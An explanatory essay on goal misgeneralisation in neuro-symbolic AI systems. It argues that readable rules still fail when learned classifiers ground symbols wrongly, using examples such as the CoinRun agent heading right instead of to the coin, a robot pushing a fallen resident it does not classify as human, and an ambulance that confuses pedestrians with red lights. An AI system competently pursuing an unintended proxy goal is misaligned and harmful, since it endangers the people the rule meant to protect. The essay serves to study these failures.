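# Symbolic goals over learned perception: does goal misgeneralisation return through symbol grounding?

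## Symbolic goals, learned classifiers and goal misgeneralisation

A hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, AI system combines neural networks with explicit rules or a planner. The networks learn from examples to turn raw input, such as camera images, into symbols, and the rules or planner then act on those symbols. Engineers propose such systems for robots, vehicles and software agents, largely because people can read the rules. Readable rules might also remedy goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Whether they do depends on the networks that decide when each symbol applies, since those networks also learn from examples.

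### From camera image to action

Suppose a household robot carrying laundry down a hallway has a single rule: never move into a space occupied by a human. Its camera produces an image, which is a large grid of numbers. In practice, nobody can write a formula by hand that identifies humans from those numbers, so engineers train a neural network to do it. This network, the grounding classifier, takes in the image and outputs values for a short list of concepts, which are statements that are true or false in a given situation, such as "human in the space ahead" or "door open". Each value is usually a probability, for example 0.97, and the robot treats the concept as true if the value is above some threshold.

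The rule applies only at this stage. If "human in the space ahead" is true, the rule forbids the action "move forward". The planner removes that action from its list and chooses "wait" instead, so the motors stay still.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses f for the classifier and β for the layer that applies the rules. For an image x, f(x) is the set of concepts and β(f(x)) is the decision. β never receives x, so if f classifies a hallway as empty, β permits the move, and the logic is correct even if the classification is wrong. The robot's effective goal is therefore β(f(x)), the rule applied to the classifier's output.

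More complete designs pass the classifier's confidence to the planner along with its label. Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, propose such a pipeline for factory and household robots, with human proximity among its concepts. In their worked example, a robot that fastens screws, the vision model identifies a screw with confidence 0.93 and its thread size with only 0.70, while the thread size of the hole comes from the design files with confidence 1.00. The planner can avoid acting on low-confidence facts, and it checks every plan against the rules before the robot moves. That check applies to the planner's internal model of the scene, which comes largely from the vision model. The paper reports no trials.

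How f learns also matters. Engineers can label every concept in each training image, but this is expensive. More often, according to Marconato and colleagues, they label only the correct final decision, and the network must find concept values from which the rule yields that decision. The network can then learn reasoning shortcuts, in which concepts have the wrong meanings but still produce right answers.

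In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself, not only for the people who interpret it. He compared the difficulty to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. His candidate solution was a set of feature detectors, mostly learned, that pick out horses and stripes from sensory input. "Zebra" can then be defined in symbols as a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one. Harnad suggested neural networks as the learning mechanism, but said they would resolve confusion between similar things only "provisionally", because they learn from a limited sample. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, his question concerned intrinsic meaning and he aimed it at symbolic AI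 alone. The builder of a household robot has a narrower worry. She needs the symbol "human" to be true when a human is there and false otherwise, whether or not the robot understands it. Her robot also has a separate symbolic module, which Harnad did not want. He thought that people who planned to connect such a module to sensors underestimated how hard it is to pick out objects in the world.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

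Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure. Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward), with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

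The reward was correct throughout, since the agent received it only for getting coins. But on the training levels, going right produced the same reward as getting the coin, and the agent learned the goal of going right, which was apparently easier.

In the general definition, designers train an agent on a reward R and then deploy it out of distribution, in conditions that differ systematically from those in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent then earns little of R because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward R′. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent no longer does anything sensible. Langosco and colleagues make "acting capably" testable by comparing two explanations of the agent's path through the environment. The first is that something optimising a reward produced the path, and the second is that a mechanism optimising nothing produced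 it. The agent counts as goal-directed if the first explanation makes its path more probable on average.

Another of their experiments concerns perception more directly. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether the goal was the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

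Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, widen the definition to any learning system and require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that engineers could quickly tune it to perform well. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability. They illustrate both kinds of failure with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles as it followed that partner and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe its own reward. Doing nothing would have scored about zero, so the agent's competence made the outcome worse. For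 this reason, both papers describe goal misgeneralisation as more dangerous than capability failure.

The added condition matters for classifying failures in hybrid systems. If a robot drives at a person it has failed to recognise, it may seem to have a changed goal or to have lost the ability to see, depending on how broadly "capable" is defined.

### Training against proxy goals

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, but they already knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study how training can reduce goal misgeneralisation when the designers do not know which feature to vary.

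They call one layout of the environment a level. A proxy goal is a reward function that calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal on most training levels and very different behaviour on some new ones. Their running example is a mouse in a maze that should go to the cheese but could learn to go to the top-left corner instead. A level distinguishes the two goals by a margin C if some policy (way of choosing actions) that is best for the proxy earns a true reward more than C below the best achievable. A level does not distinguish them if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, as when the cheese lies in that corner. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a much larger share d of deployment.

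Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward over the training levels, but in practice it stops within some tolerance ε of the maximum. If the total reward on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average in training, because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels. So whenever α ≤ ε, some policy is near-optimal in training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls short there by more than d × C. With a tolerance of 0.01, one distinguishing level in a hundred is too few to rule this out. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the learning algorithm's biases, which the theorem does not cover.

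The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. The regret of a policy π on a level θ is its shortfall from the best possible result there:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the average total reward under the true goal. An adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is greatest, and training minimises that worst case. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner. Because the policy can observe which level it is on, a perfect policy has zero regret everywhere, and any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore loses at most ε of the true reward on any mix of levels, deployment included. The result needs some generous assumptions. The designers must be able to train on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and the reward signal must be right on those levels.

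Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tested both objectives in three grid-world mazes, with positive values of α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents trained on the standard objective, with levels drawn from a fixed distribution, misgeneralised in two of the mazes until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training, and in the third until about 1%. The regret-based methods did better in most cases. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them were robust at 1%, where the standard method failed. But in a harder maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, one of the more flexible adversaries did worse than standard training because it had to estimate regret from the best score seen so far and did so poorly. When given the exact best score for each level, the same adversary was robust in all three mazes at every positive α tested.

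The theorem is strong, but current methods fall some way short of it. The set-up also limits what the results can show about perception. The agents received each maze as a 15-by-15 grid of true-or-false values, with no camera image to interpret. Their goals went wrong even though little perception was left for them to do.

### The case for readable goals

Another option is to write the goal as an explicit rule instead of having the system learn it. If the rule is "reach the coin", anyone can check that it doesn't include "go right". This makes symbolic goals appealing as an answer to goal misgeneralisation, although the people who build hybrid systems mostly cite enforcement and auditing as their reasons.

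Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A reward or penalty can encourage a network to behave well, but it allows trade-offs and does not guarantee how the network will behave on future inputs. An explicit rule layer, which engineers call a shield, can check each proposed action and repair or reject it. A shield can also be used during training, when a robot's trial and error might hurt someone. Readable concepts also let a user trace a decision back to the symbols behind it and correct the one that was wrong. For software agents built on language models, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes neural guardrails, which work inductively, from symbolic ones, which work deductively, and favours the symbolic ones where businesses need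 guarantees. Wickramarachchi and colleagues complain that robots with a single network from camera to motor offer few ways to state or audit what the robot must not do.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) have experts write the safety rules in advance, on the ground that the responsible institution should always make the normative decision. Their system, NEUPRO, learns only to ground the predicates. Shown a robot arm holding scissors near a person, it returns "unsafe" together with the rule and the two facts that triggered it. Its safety verdicts were right for 92% of scenes across all seven test tasks together. On individual tasks, they were right for 92 to 100% of scenes, compared with 79 to 98% for opaque classifiers trained separately for each task. Its predicates also stayed accurate on objects and tasks outside their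 training, which is evidence that learned concepts can carry over, but this evidence is limited because the direct test of the eight predicates used five images for each.

Marra and colleagues state a condition on all these benefits. A guarantee covers the user's actual requirement only if the rule captures that requirement and the symbols keep their intended meaning.

### Three faults to keep apart

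When the household robot moves into an occupied space, the cause may lie in β or in f, and f can fail in two different ways.

The rule may be wrong. "Never move into a space occupied by a human" does not cover a toddler who is about to step into that space, so a robot with perfect perception could obey the rule and still knock the child over. Shah and colleagues distinguish this kind of fault, a flawed specification, from goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the specification is correct. Ye and colleagues list a version of this fault among NEUPRO's limitations. The system may miss a violation if the experts leave out a rule, and it has no rules about where a moving object is heading because it judges still images. A better classifier would not fix such a fault, but someone who read β carefully might find it.

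The rule can also be right while the classifier makes an ordinary error on a familiar input. Suppose the engineers trained f on thousands of pictures of people in hallways, and it misses the person in one out of two hundred similar pictures. They can measure that rate beforehand on pictures held back from training and decide whether it is tolerable. They can lower it with more data or a second camera, or by making the robot stop at a lower probability. NEUPRO got 8% of scenes wrong in the joint test, and most of those errors were probably of this kind, since the rules were given and the test scenes came from the same collection as the training scenes.

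Classifier misgeneralisation is harder to measure. In Shah and colleagues' general account of such failures, training can produce either of two functions that both do well on the training data but disagree on new data. Which one results depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance. Suppose everyone in the hallway pictures was standing. One possible f has learned to detect humans, and another has learned to detect upright figures. Both get the same score on the held-back pictures, because everyone in those is standing too, and the rule is worded the same in both robots. If a resident then falls and lies on the floor, the robot that detects humans stops, but the one that detects upright figures drives on. It will do so every time someone is lying down, whatever its measured error rate.

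In practice the two classifier faults can be hard to tell apart. NEUPRO relies on a pretrained object detector, and when the detector misses an object, the rules have no information about it. The miss is an ordinary error if the scene resembles the detector's training images and misgeneralisation if it does not. People who deploy a large pretrained network may have no good way to find out which it is.

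## The argument that the risk returns through the classifiers

A robot that has learned to recognise humans only as upright figures can follow its rule about humans exactly and still drive at someone lying on the floor. The general argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The rule has no access to the world except through the classifier: β receives f(x) and never x.
2. Engineers train f on a finite set of examples.
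3. Many functions fit those examples equally well and disagree on other inputs.
4. The planner works equally well whatever its symbols stand for in the world.
5. So the system can competently pursue β(f(x)) in conditions where β(f(x)) differs from the intended goal.

The conclusion concerns what can happen, and nothing in the premises gives a probability.

People who build hybrid systems openly accept the first premise. Marra and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception, and Wickramarachchi and colleagues claim only that their robot's plans are checkable "with respect to the abstract model and stated assumptions". A robot may also have safety devices that bypass the classifier, such as a bumper switch that cuts the motors on contact. These can limit the damage, but they don't help the rule apply.

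Training data are finite, and image classification offers many examples of functions that agree on those data but disagree elsewhere. Shah and colleagues collect several cases. In one, researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers had chosen the wolf pictures to produce this effect, but nobody planned it in two medical cases. A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and a pneumonia classifier gave higher probabilities to X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. If a farm alarm used the wolf classifier with the rule "sound the siren if a wolf is near the sheep", it would sound for a husky in snow and miss a wolf in summer.

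The rule "reach the coin" can fail in the same way. If the coin is next to the right-hand wall in every training image, a coin detector may learn to detect the wall instead. An agent with a correct rule would then run to the end of the level, much as the CoinRun agent did.

*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, illustrates the claim about the planner with a small causal model in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet. The post replaces every label with a random string, which leaves the mathematics unchanged because it never depended on the labels. Similarly, if an engineer renames "human in the space ahead" to "G0417", the robot's planner makes the same plans.

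As worded, though, the fourth premise claims too much. The planner stays competent at satisfying rules over symbols, but whether the robot behaves competently in a hallway depends on its other symbols. If its concepts for doors, walls and floors are also wrong, it will not pursue any goal competently. The argument therefore needs a partial failure, in which a symbol in the goal loses its meaning but the symbols that guide movement keep theirs.

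Shah and colleagues describe a flight-booking assistant, and their example can be adapted to show that it matters little where the learned part sits. The assistant computes three features of each flight (its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night) and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. The user, Alice, has true weights of −1, −5 and −3. From two of her past choices, the assistant infers weights of 1, −5 and 2. These reproduce both choices but make the assistant prefer expensive night flights.

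Suppose instead that engineers write in Alice's true weights by hand and train the feature detectors on her two past choices. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight available, which flew at night. A detector that swaps day and night still reproduces both choices, because the penalty for stops outweighs every other difference between the flights. If the assistant must then choose between a day flight and a night flight, both non-stop and at the same price, it books the night flight. Alice prefers to fly by day, and the assistant makes this mistake even though its weights are all correct and she could read them herself.

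### Right answers from wrong symbols

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) defines terms that make the argument more exact. Let α(x) be the symbols that truly describe an input x, and let o(x) be the right final answer. A system is symbol correct on x if the symbols it assigns are the true ones, f(x) = α(x), and output correct on x if applying the rule β to its symbols gives the right answer, β(f(x)) = o(x). If the rule is right, so that β(α(x)) = o(x), symbol correctness guarantees output correctness, but not vice versa.

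Their main example is a system that looks at two handwritten digits and reports the sum. Shown a 3 and a 5, it may read them correctly and answer 8, or it may misread them as 4 and 4 and still answer 8. In the second case its output is correct but its symbols are not. With some rules this can happen on every input. For example, if a system reports whether two handwritten bits differ, and its network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, it will always give the right answer despite misreading both bits.

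When the only labels are final answers, no choice of network, training data or training method removes that possibility, because the two readings fit those answers equally well. The result assumes that the network gets no other information about the true symbols, such as from earlier training on labelled digits. Bembenek and Murray also call the bits an extreme case, since many rules tie the answer more closely to the symbols.

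*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives less contrived examples. In one, a trained neuro-symbolic system correctly answers a question about a picture of simple shapes, even though it has labelled a sphere that looks large as "small". The examples were chosen to illustrate a point, so they show that the fault occurs in working systems, but not how often.

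Wrong symbols can stay harmless until someone changes the rule. If an engineer replaces "add the two digits" with "subtract the second from the first", a symbol-correct system gives −2 for the 3 and the 5 with no further training, but the system that reads them as 4 and 4 gives 0. A hybrid system can therefore leave its training conditions when someone edits β, even if what the camera sees stays the same. This is a problem because easy editing is one of the attractions of readable rules.

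It also limits what a formal proof can establish. One can prove from the addition rule that the sum is at least as large as either digit. If the system is symbol correct, this proof covers the digits on the page; otherwise it covers only what Bembenek and Murray call the "perceived" digits. Likewise, the household robot's certificate would guarantee only that the robot "never enters a space that it perceives as occupied by a human". Marconato and colleagues have the same worry about formally verifying that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians, because the proof is worth little if the symbol "pedestrian" has the wrong meaning.

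Direct labels for each concept rule out the 4-and-4 reading, at least on the training examples. But if every labelled human was standing, the classifier can still learn "upright figure" instead of "human". The argument therefore also applies to carefully labelled systems, and the rest of this section assumes labelled concepts unless it mentions final answers.

### How a planner concentrates the misses

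A classifier's miss rate can understate the risk once a planner acts on its output. Suppose a delivery robot in a busy building can choose among 1,000 routes, 950 of which contain people. The classifier labels each route "occupied" or "empty", and it labels all 50 empty routes correctly. The planner picks at random among the routes labelled empty.

If the classifier misses 1% of occupied routes, it wrongly labels 9.5 of them empty on average. The planner then chooses from 59.5 routes, and 9.5 of those, or 16%, contain people. At a miss rate of 20%, it chooses from 240 routes, of which 190 contain people, or 79%. In general, if a share p of routes is occupied and the miss rate is m, the share of occupied routes among those labelled empty is

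pm / (pm + 1 − p).

| Occupied routes out of 1,000 | Miss rate | Labelled empty | Of these, occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 1% | 59.5 | 9.5 (16%) |
| 950 | 20% | 240 | 190 (79%) |
| 100 | 1% | 901 | 1 (0.1%) |
| 100 | 20% | 920 | 20 (2%) |

The lower half of the table shows how much the risk depends on the building. When only 100 routes contain people, the risk is about 2% per trip even with the bad classifier. An engineer who knows only that the classifier catches 99% of occupied routes cannot tell whether the robot will meet someone on one trip in six or one in nine hundred.

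The classifier still helps in every row. A robot that ignored it and picked a route at random would meet people on 95% of trips in the crowded building. But a robot that stayed at its dock would meet nobody, and this one is dangerous because it acts confidently on the label "empty". The planner in the example doesn't search for the classifier's mistakes. If it preferred short routes and the missed people tended to be on the shortest ones, the robot would meet people on a larger share of trips. A system that learns by trial and error may also come to favour whatever the classifier gets wrong.

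The arithmetic is the same whatever causes the classifier to miss people. The 1% could be its ordinary error rate, measured in an office where everyone walks upright, and the 20% could be its error rate in a care home, where many residents lie down. If a second classifier also had a 1% error rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, both would miss a given occupied route once in 10,000 times, and the share in the crowded building would fall from 16% to about 0.2%. But if both had learned from the same pictures of standing people, they might miss the same residents, and the share would hardly change.

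### A failure of goals or of capabilities?

Critics can accept all of this and still object to calling the problem goal misgeneralisation. They may say that a robot that fails to see a person has poor perception, which is a lack of capability.

The robot with the "upright figure" classifier is a case of goal misgeneralisation under Langosco and colleagues' definition. It earns little of the intended reward, and its path is well explained by a goal of delivering laundry and avoiding upright figures. Langosco and colleagues' account of CoinRun doesn't strictly separate perception from goals either, since they write that the agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. They suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding the reward. But they think the distinction is hard to draw for systems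 trained on labelled examples, as grounding classifiers usually are.

Under the stricter test of Shah and colleagues, a system is capable of the intended task if engineers could quickly tune it to do that task in the new setting. Suppose the robot's network already responds differently to a person on the floor and to a heap of clothes, and a few hundred labelled pictures would connect that response to the symbol "human". Then the robot was capable of obeying the intended rule, and its failure was one of goals. If the hallway was so dark that the image contained no trace of the person, no tuning would help, and the failure was one of capability. The flight assistant could fail in either way. Swapped day and night labels are a failure of goals, because an engineer can swap them back in a minute. But if the assistant has no feature for layovers, an engineer cannot make it avoid flights with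 long ones, and that failure is one of capability. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and it does not specify how much tuning still counts as quick.

They also require the behaviour to fit some identifiable goal nearly perfectly. This rules out the classifier that misses one person in a hundred for no particular reason, since no sensible description of a goal picks out those misses. Behaviour that fits "avoid upright figures" can meet this requirement, because that is a sensible description of a goal.

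The design of the system matters at least as much as the definition. Suppose first that the robot has one classifier, and that both the rule and the movement planner use its output. When the classifier misses the resident on the floor, the planner treats the floor as clear. The robot drives into her and gets stuck, so the laundry doesn't arrive either. Almost anyone would call this a capability failure.

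Now suppose that the robot also has a depth sensor and a detailed model of how objects move. It uses the "human" classifier only to apply the rule "never push a human", since it is allowed to push bags and boxes aside. The depth sensor registers the resident as a long, low object in the robot's path, and the model correctly predicts how she will slide if pushed. The classifier returns false for "human", so the robot pushes her against the wall and delivers the laundry. It had enough information to go around her, but used it to push her efficiently. If a little tuning would have corrected the classifier, this is goal misgeneralisation under both definitions.

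Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why the difference matters in practice. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models, one predicting the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicting the reward of a state. Improving the state predictor would normally reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In a hybrid robot, the rule and its classifiers take the place of the reward model. A robot with a crude model of motion might bump into the resident, fail to move her and give up, whereas one with a better model would succeed in moving her. Ngo and colleagues' reasoning about this type of design is hard to fault, but they report no experiment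 on it.

So improvements elsewhere in the system tend to fix the robot with the shared classifier only if they also improve that classifier, and they can make the robot with the richer world model more harmful. Many real designs fall between these two. PlaNet, a planning agent that Ngo and colleagues use as an illustration, has separate models for predicting states and rewards, but both use the same learned summary of the agent's observations. Neither model can use information that the summary omits, and the reward model may also fail to use information that the summary contains.

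A single error can count as both kinds of failure. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concerns agents that propose their own targets and use a learned evaluator to estimate whether each target is feasible. Judging feasibility is a matter of capability, because it requires understanding what the agent can do. But an evaluator that approves bad targets also changes which targets the agent pursues. Reducing the evaluator's mistakes therefore reduces both kinds of failure.

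*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests that in realistic settings a wrong goal may often make a system visibly incompetent, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system that visibly fails. This is reassuring about the robot that gets stuck, but less so about the robot that delivers the laundry. In either case, developers would see the failure before deployment only if they had tested the robot with someone lying on the floor.

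### The defence of hybrid designs

The best defence of symbolic goals is that a single network running from camera to motor has the same perception problem, since it also has to learn what humans look like from a finite set of pictures. Its goal is learned too, and nobody can read it. Writing the goal down removes one source of error and leaves engineers with classifiers they would have needed anyway.

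This is right as a claim about the goal, and it is enough to show that a hybrid system can be safer than an end-to-end one. But the hybrid system can add errors of its own. Its classifier reduces a scene to a few values, and the rule cannot recover anything the classifier discards. An end-to-end network might slow down in front of a strange shape on the floor, even without a label for it. A hybrid robot whose only symbols are "human" and "door open" has no symbol that would make it slow down, unless its designers add one for unfamiliar objects. Training on final answers can also attach unintended meanings to the symbols, and a user who trusts the printed word "human" may be worse off than one who knows she cannot read the network at all.

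Defenders can add that engineers can test named concepts one at a time. The output "human" has a name and a value, so engineers can check it against as many labelled pictures as they can collect, whereas nobody knows where in an end-to-end network to find its representation of a human. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, go further and propose to query and correct an ordinary trained network in this way. They took the image classifier GoogLeNet and trained small detectors to read concepts such as "stripes" and "member of the horse family" from its internal activity, using 150 examples and 150 counterexamples of each concept. They could then score logical statements about the network on a scale from 0 to 1. "Anything horse-like with stripes is a zebra" scored 0.98 over 3,000 images.

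They then showed the network a quagga, an extinct, brown-striped relative of the zebra, and the network classified it as a zebra. To change this, they added the rule that a horse-like, striped animal that isn't black and white is not a zebra. The rule's score rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five more rounds of training. The quagga's score as a zebra fell to 0.08, while the network still recognised it as horse-like and striped.

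The experiment shows that a readable concept can make correction quick and precise, but the correction depended on somebody thinking of the quagga. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez suggest that users look for undesired behaviour by querying known exceptions, but the case of the resident on the floor is dangerous because it was not a known exception. The new rule also relies on a detector for "black and white", which was also learned from a limited set of pictures, so it might fail to recognise a zebra photographed at sunset.

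Marra and colleagues, who favour explicit concepts, list some of their drawbacks. Systems that learn concepts directly need someone to choose the vocabulary and usually to label every concept. Newer versions avoid the labelling by taking concepts from large pretrained networks, but they may also inherit those networks' errors.

Another advantage is that investigators can trace a fault to a specific component, which makes repair after an accident easier than with a single opaque network. When the household robot hits someone, an investigator can check whether the symbol "human" was set to true at that moment. If it was false, she can retrain the classifier and leave the planner and the rules alone. The system of Wickramarachchi and colleagues would make this easier still, since it records a source and a confidence for each fact.

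Being able to trace the fault to a classifier does less to prevent the accident, because the log contains "human: false, move permitted" whether the scene was safe or misread. An investigator needs other evidence, such as a photograph or an injury, to tell the two apart. Marra and colleagues grant that an explanation drawn from the symbols is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols. A single error can also disable several safeguards, because when the classifier misses a person, every rule that mentions "human" fails at once, including any backup rule that uses the same symbol.

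In the proposal by Wickramarachchi and colleagues, the robot keeps learning after deployment, and experts review changes to its rules and tables. The perception network also changes in response to how earlier actions turned out, but the proposal describes no comparable expert review of those changes. If there is none, the meaning of "human" could shift over months of operation while the wording of the approved rule stays the same.

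The last argument in defence of symbolic goals is that they need only a small vocabulary. A robot's safety rules might use only a few dozen concepts, and an institution could test each one thoroughly, with pictures of people lying down, crouching, in wheelchairs and under blankets. Nobody could do the same for every behaviour of a large network. This is a good reason to keep safety rules short, but a single symbol such as "human" still has to cover every posture, garment and kind of light. Testers can check every concept on the list, but they have no complete list of the situations in which each concept must hold.

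### Advocates and sceptics

Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City, University of London, is among the most committed advocates of neuro-symbolic methods for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. He and Wagner call the usual approach, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, unethical and ineffective. They want alignment to happen during training, in repeated cycles of extracting symbolic knowledge from the network, having a person inspect and revise it, and training the revised knowledge back into the network.

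They know about reasoning shortcuts and expect the cycle to mitigate them, since a person compares the network's concepts with her own on each pass. They do not test this expectation on a network with a known shortcut. Their reported successes in fairness, on predictions of income, credit risk and repeat offending, provide little evidence about it either. Such data usually record a person's gender in a table column, so the system doesn't have to recognise it from raw input.

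D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, makes a broader claim that bears directly on unfamiliar conditions. He argues that once someone has extracted a general rule from a network, the rule applies beyond the training data. For example, a network may learn from towers of blocks that when tower A is taller than B, and B taller than C, A must also be taller than C. The same rule for "greater than" holds for towers of any height and for numbers. Marra and colleagues cite experiments consistent with this, in which systems trained on short additions handled longer ones and systems trained on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle handled more disks.

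These are real successes outside the training data, but the problems were new in their length. The rule extrapolates over symbols that are already correct, and it cannot determine whether a tower photographed from an odd angle is the taller one. D'Avila Garcez concedes much of this. He writes that an extracted rule describes the network only up to some error, and that it represents the network rather than the world. He hopes that repeated cycles will bring the system closer to the world, but with "no guarantees".

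The LessWrong post about labels disputes advocates' assumption that symbolic models are readable. It argues that interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, which a label doesn't show. A node called "tree" in a logical model is no easier to check than a neuron that seems to respond to trees. The label may also fool people into thinking that they understand the node, a mistake they are less likely to make with the neuron.

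That warning about labels is fair, but the conclusion goes too far. A label records what the designers meant, so testers can use it to decide which pictures to collect and which answers to expect. A reviewer of the post also found its title too strong, for a different reason. A model that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters can reasonably be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is readable. Hybrid robots fall between these cases, because their rules may fit on a page while their classifiers have millions of parameters.

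In another LessWrong thread, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a user who had been studying HOUDINI, a system that assembles trainable networks into readable programs, asked why safety researchers paid such methods so little attention. One commenter doubted that a new company could reach general AI by a different method before the large laboratories did, and thought it more realistic to show quickly that the method worked, was safer and caused only modest delays, and then persuade a leading laboratory to adopt it. Another said that nobody knows of a neuro-symbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning, but thought it a big mistake that so little alignment research goes into such systems.

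## A driving model that takes pedestrians for red lights

The example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights makes the argument precise enough that we can count the ways symbols can go wrong. The car's engineers label only the final decision, stop or go, and leave the network to learn what the symbols mean. The symbols can then end up with the wrong meanings even if the training images cover every situation.

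The images come from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam frames from real traffic. In the simplified version in Marconato and colleagues' overview, the classifier f outputs one probability for "pedestrian" and one for "red light". The rule β is "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, otherwise go".

Suppose f gives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". Assuming the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. Training adjusts f to make the recorded decision more probable. If f had given 0.2 for "red light" and 0.9 for "pedestrian", the probability of "stop" would also have been 0.92, so training does not favour one reading over the other.

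A classifier that swaps pedestrians and red lights therefore makes the right decision on every image, and so does one that reports a red light whenever it detects either. A held-out test set doesn't expose them, because their decisions are correct there too. Only the explanation is wrong. If a pedestrian steps into an otherwise clear street, the car stops and gives "red light" as its reason.

The CoinRun agent also learned one of two goals that earned the same reward, but the designers could expose the difference by moving the coin. In the driving model, no image can expose it while the rule stays the same, because the correct and swapped classifiers lead to the same decision even when only a pedestrian is present. The minimax-regret training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues wouldn't help either, because its adversary looks for situations in which the wrong goal earns less reward, and no such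 situations exist under this rule.

### The ambulance

As with the misread digits, the mistake matters once someone uses the classifier with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine it in an autonomous ambulance, which may proceed in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. This rule treats pedestrians and red lights differently, so confusing them can change the decision. The table shows the ambulance's decisions in an emergency with the correct classifier and with three faulty ones. All four classifiers lead to identical decisions under the old rule.

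| Actually present | Correct classifier | Swaps the two | Calls both "red light" | Calls both "pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | go | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go | go | stop |
| Both | stop | stop | go | stop |

With the swapped classifier, the ambulance waits at a red light when the junction is empty and drives at a pedestrian in an otherwise clear street. If the classifier labels everything a red light, the ambulance stops for nobody. If it labels everything a pedestrian, the ambulance never passes a red light, which makes it slow but safe. The engineers cannot tell from their training scores which of the four classifiers they have.

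The ambulance is a thought experiment, but it fits the definitions of goal misgeneralisation well. If other parts of the system handle steering and speed, the ambulance with the swapped classifier competently pursues a recognisable wrong goal, stopping for lights and not for people. An engineer could repair it by exchanging two outputs, so it also meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that the system be capable of the intended task. It differs from familiar cases in having explicitly written rules, both of which are correct.

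The ambulance also obeys its rule throughout. Some hybrid systems guarantee this, such as DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with a probabilistic logic program and gives zero probability to any decision that conflicts with the rule, given the concepts. The guarantee holds even when the concepts are wrong. The ambulance has classified the road as free of pedestrians, and its rule permits it to go on such a road.

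Marconato and colleagues accept this, but write that reasoning shortcuts are not a problem if people want only accurate decisions that comply with the rule. This may apply to a car that will always drive under its original rule, in traffic like that of its training. Its owners still cannot safely reuse its concepts under another rule or trust its explanations, although reuse and explanation were two of the main reasons for giving it symbols.

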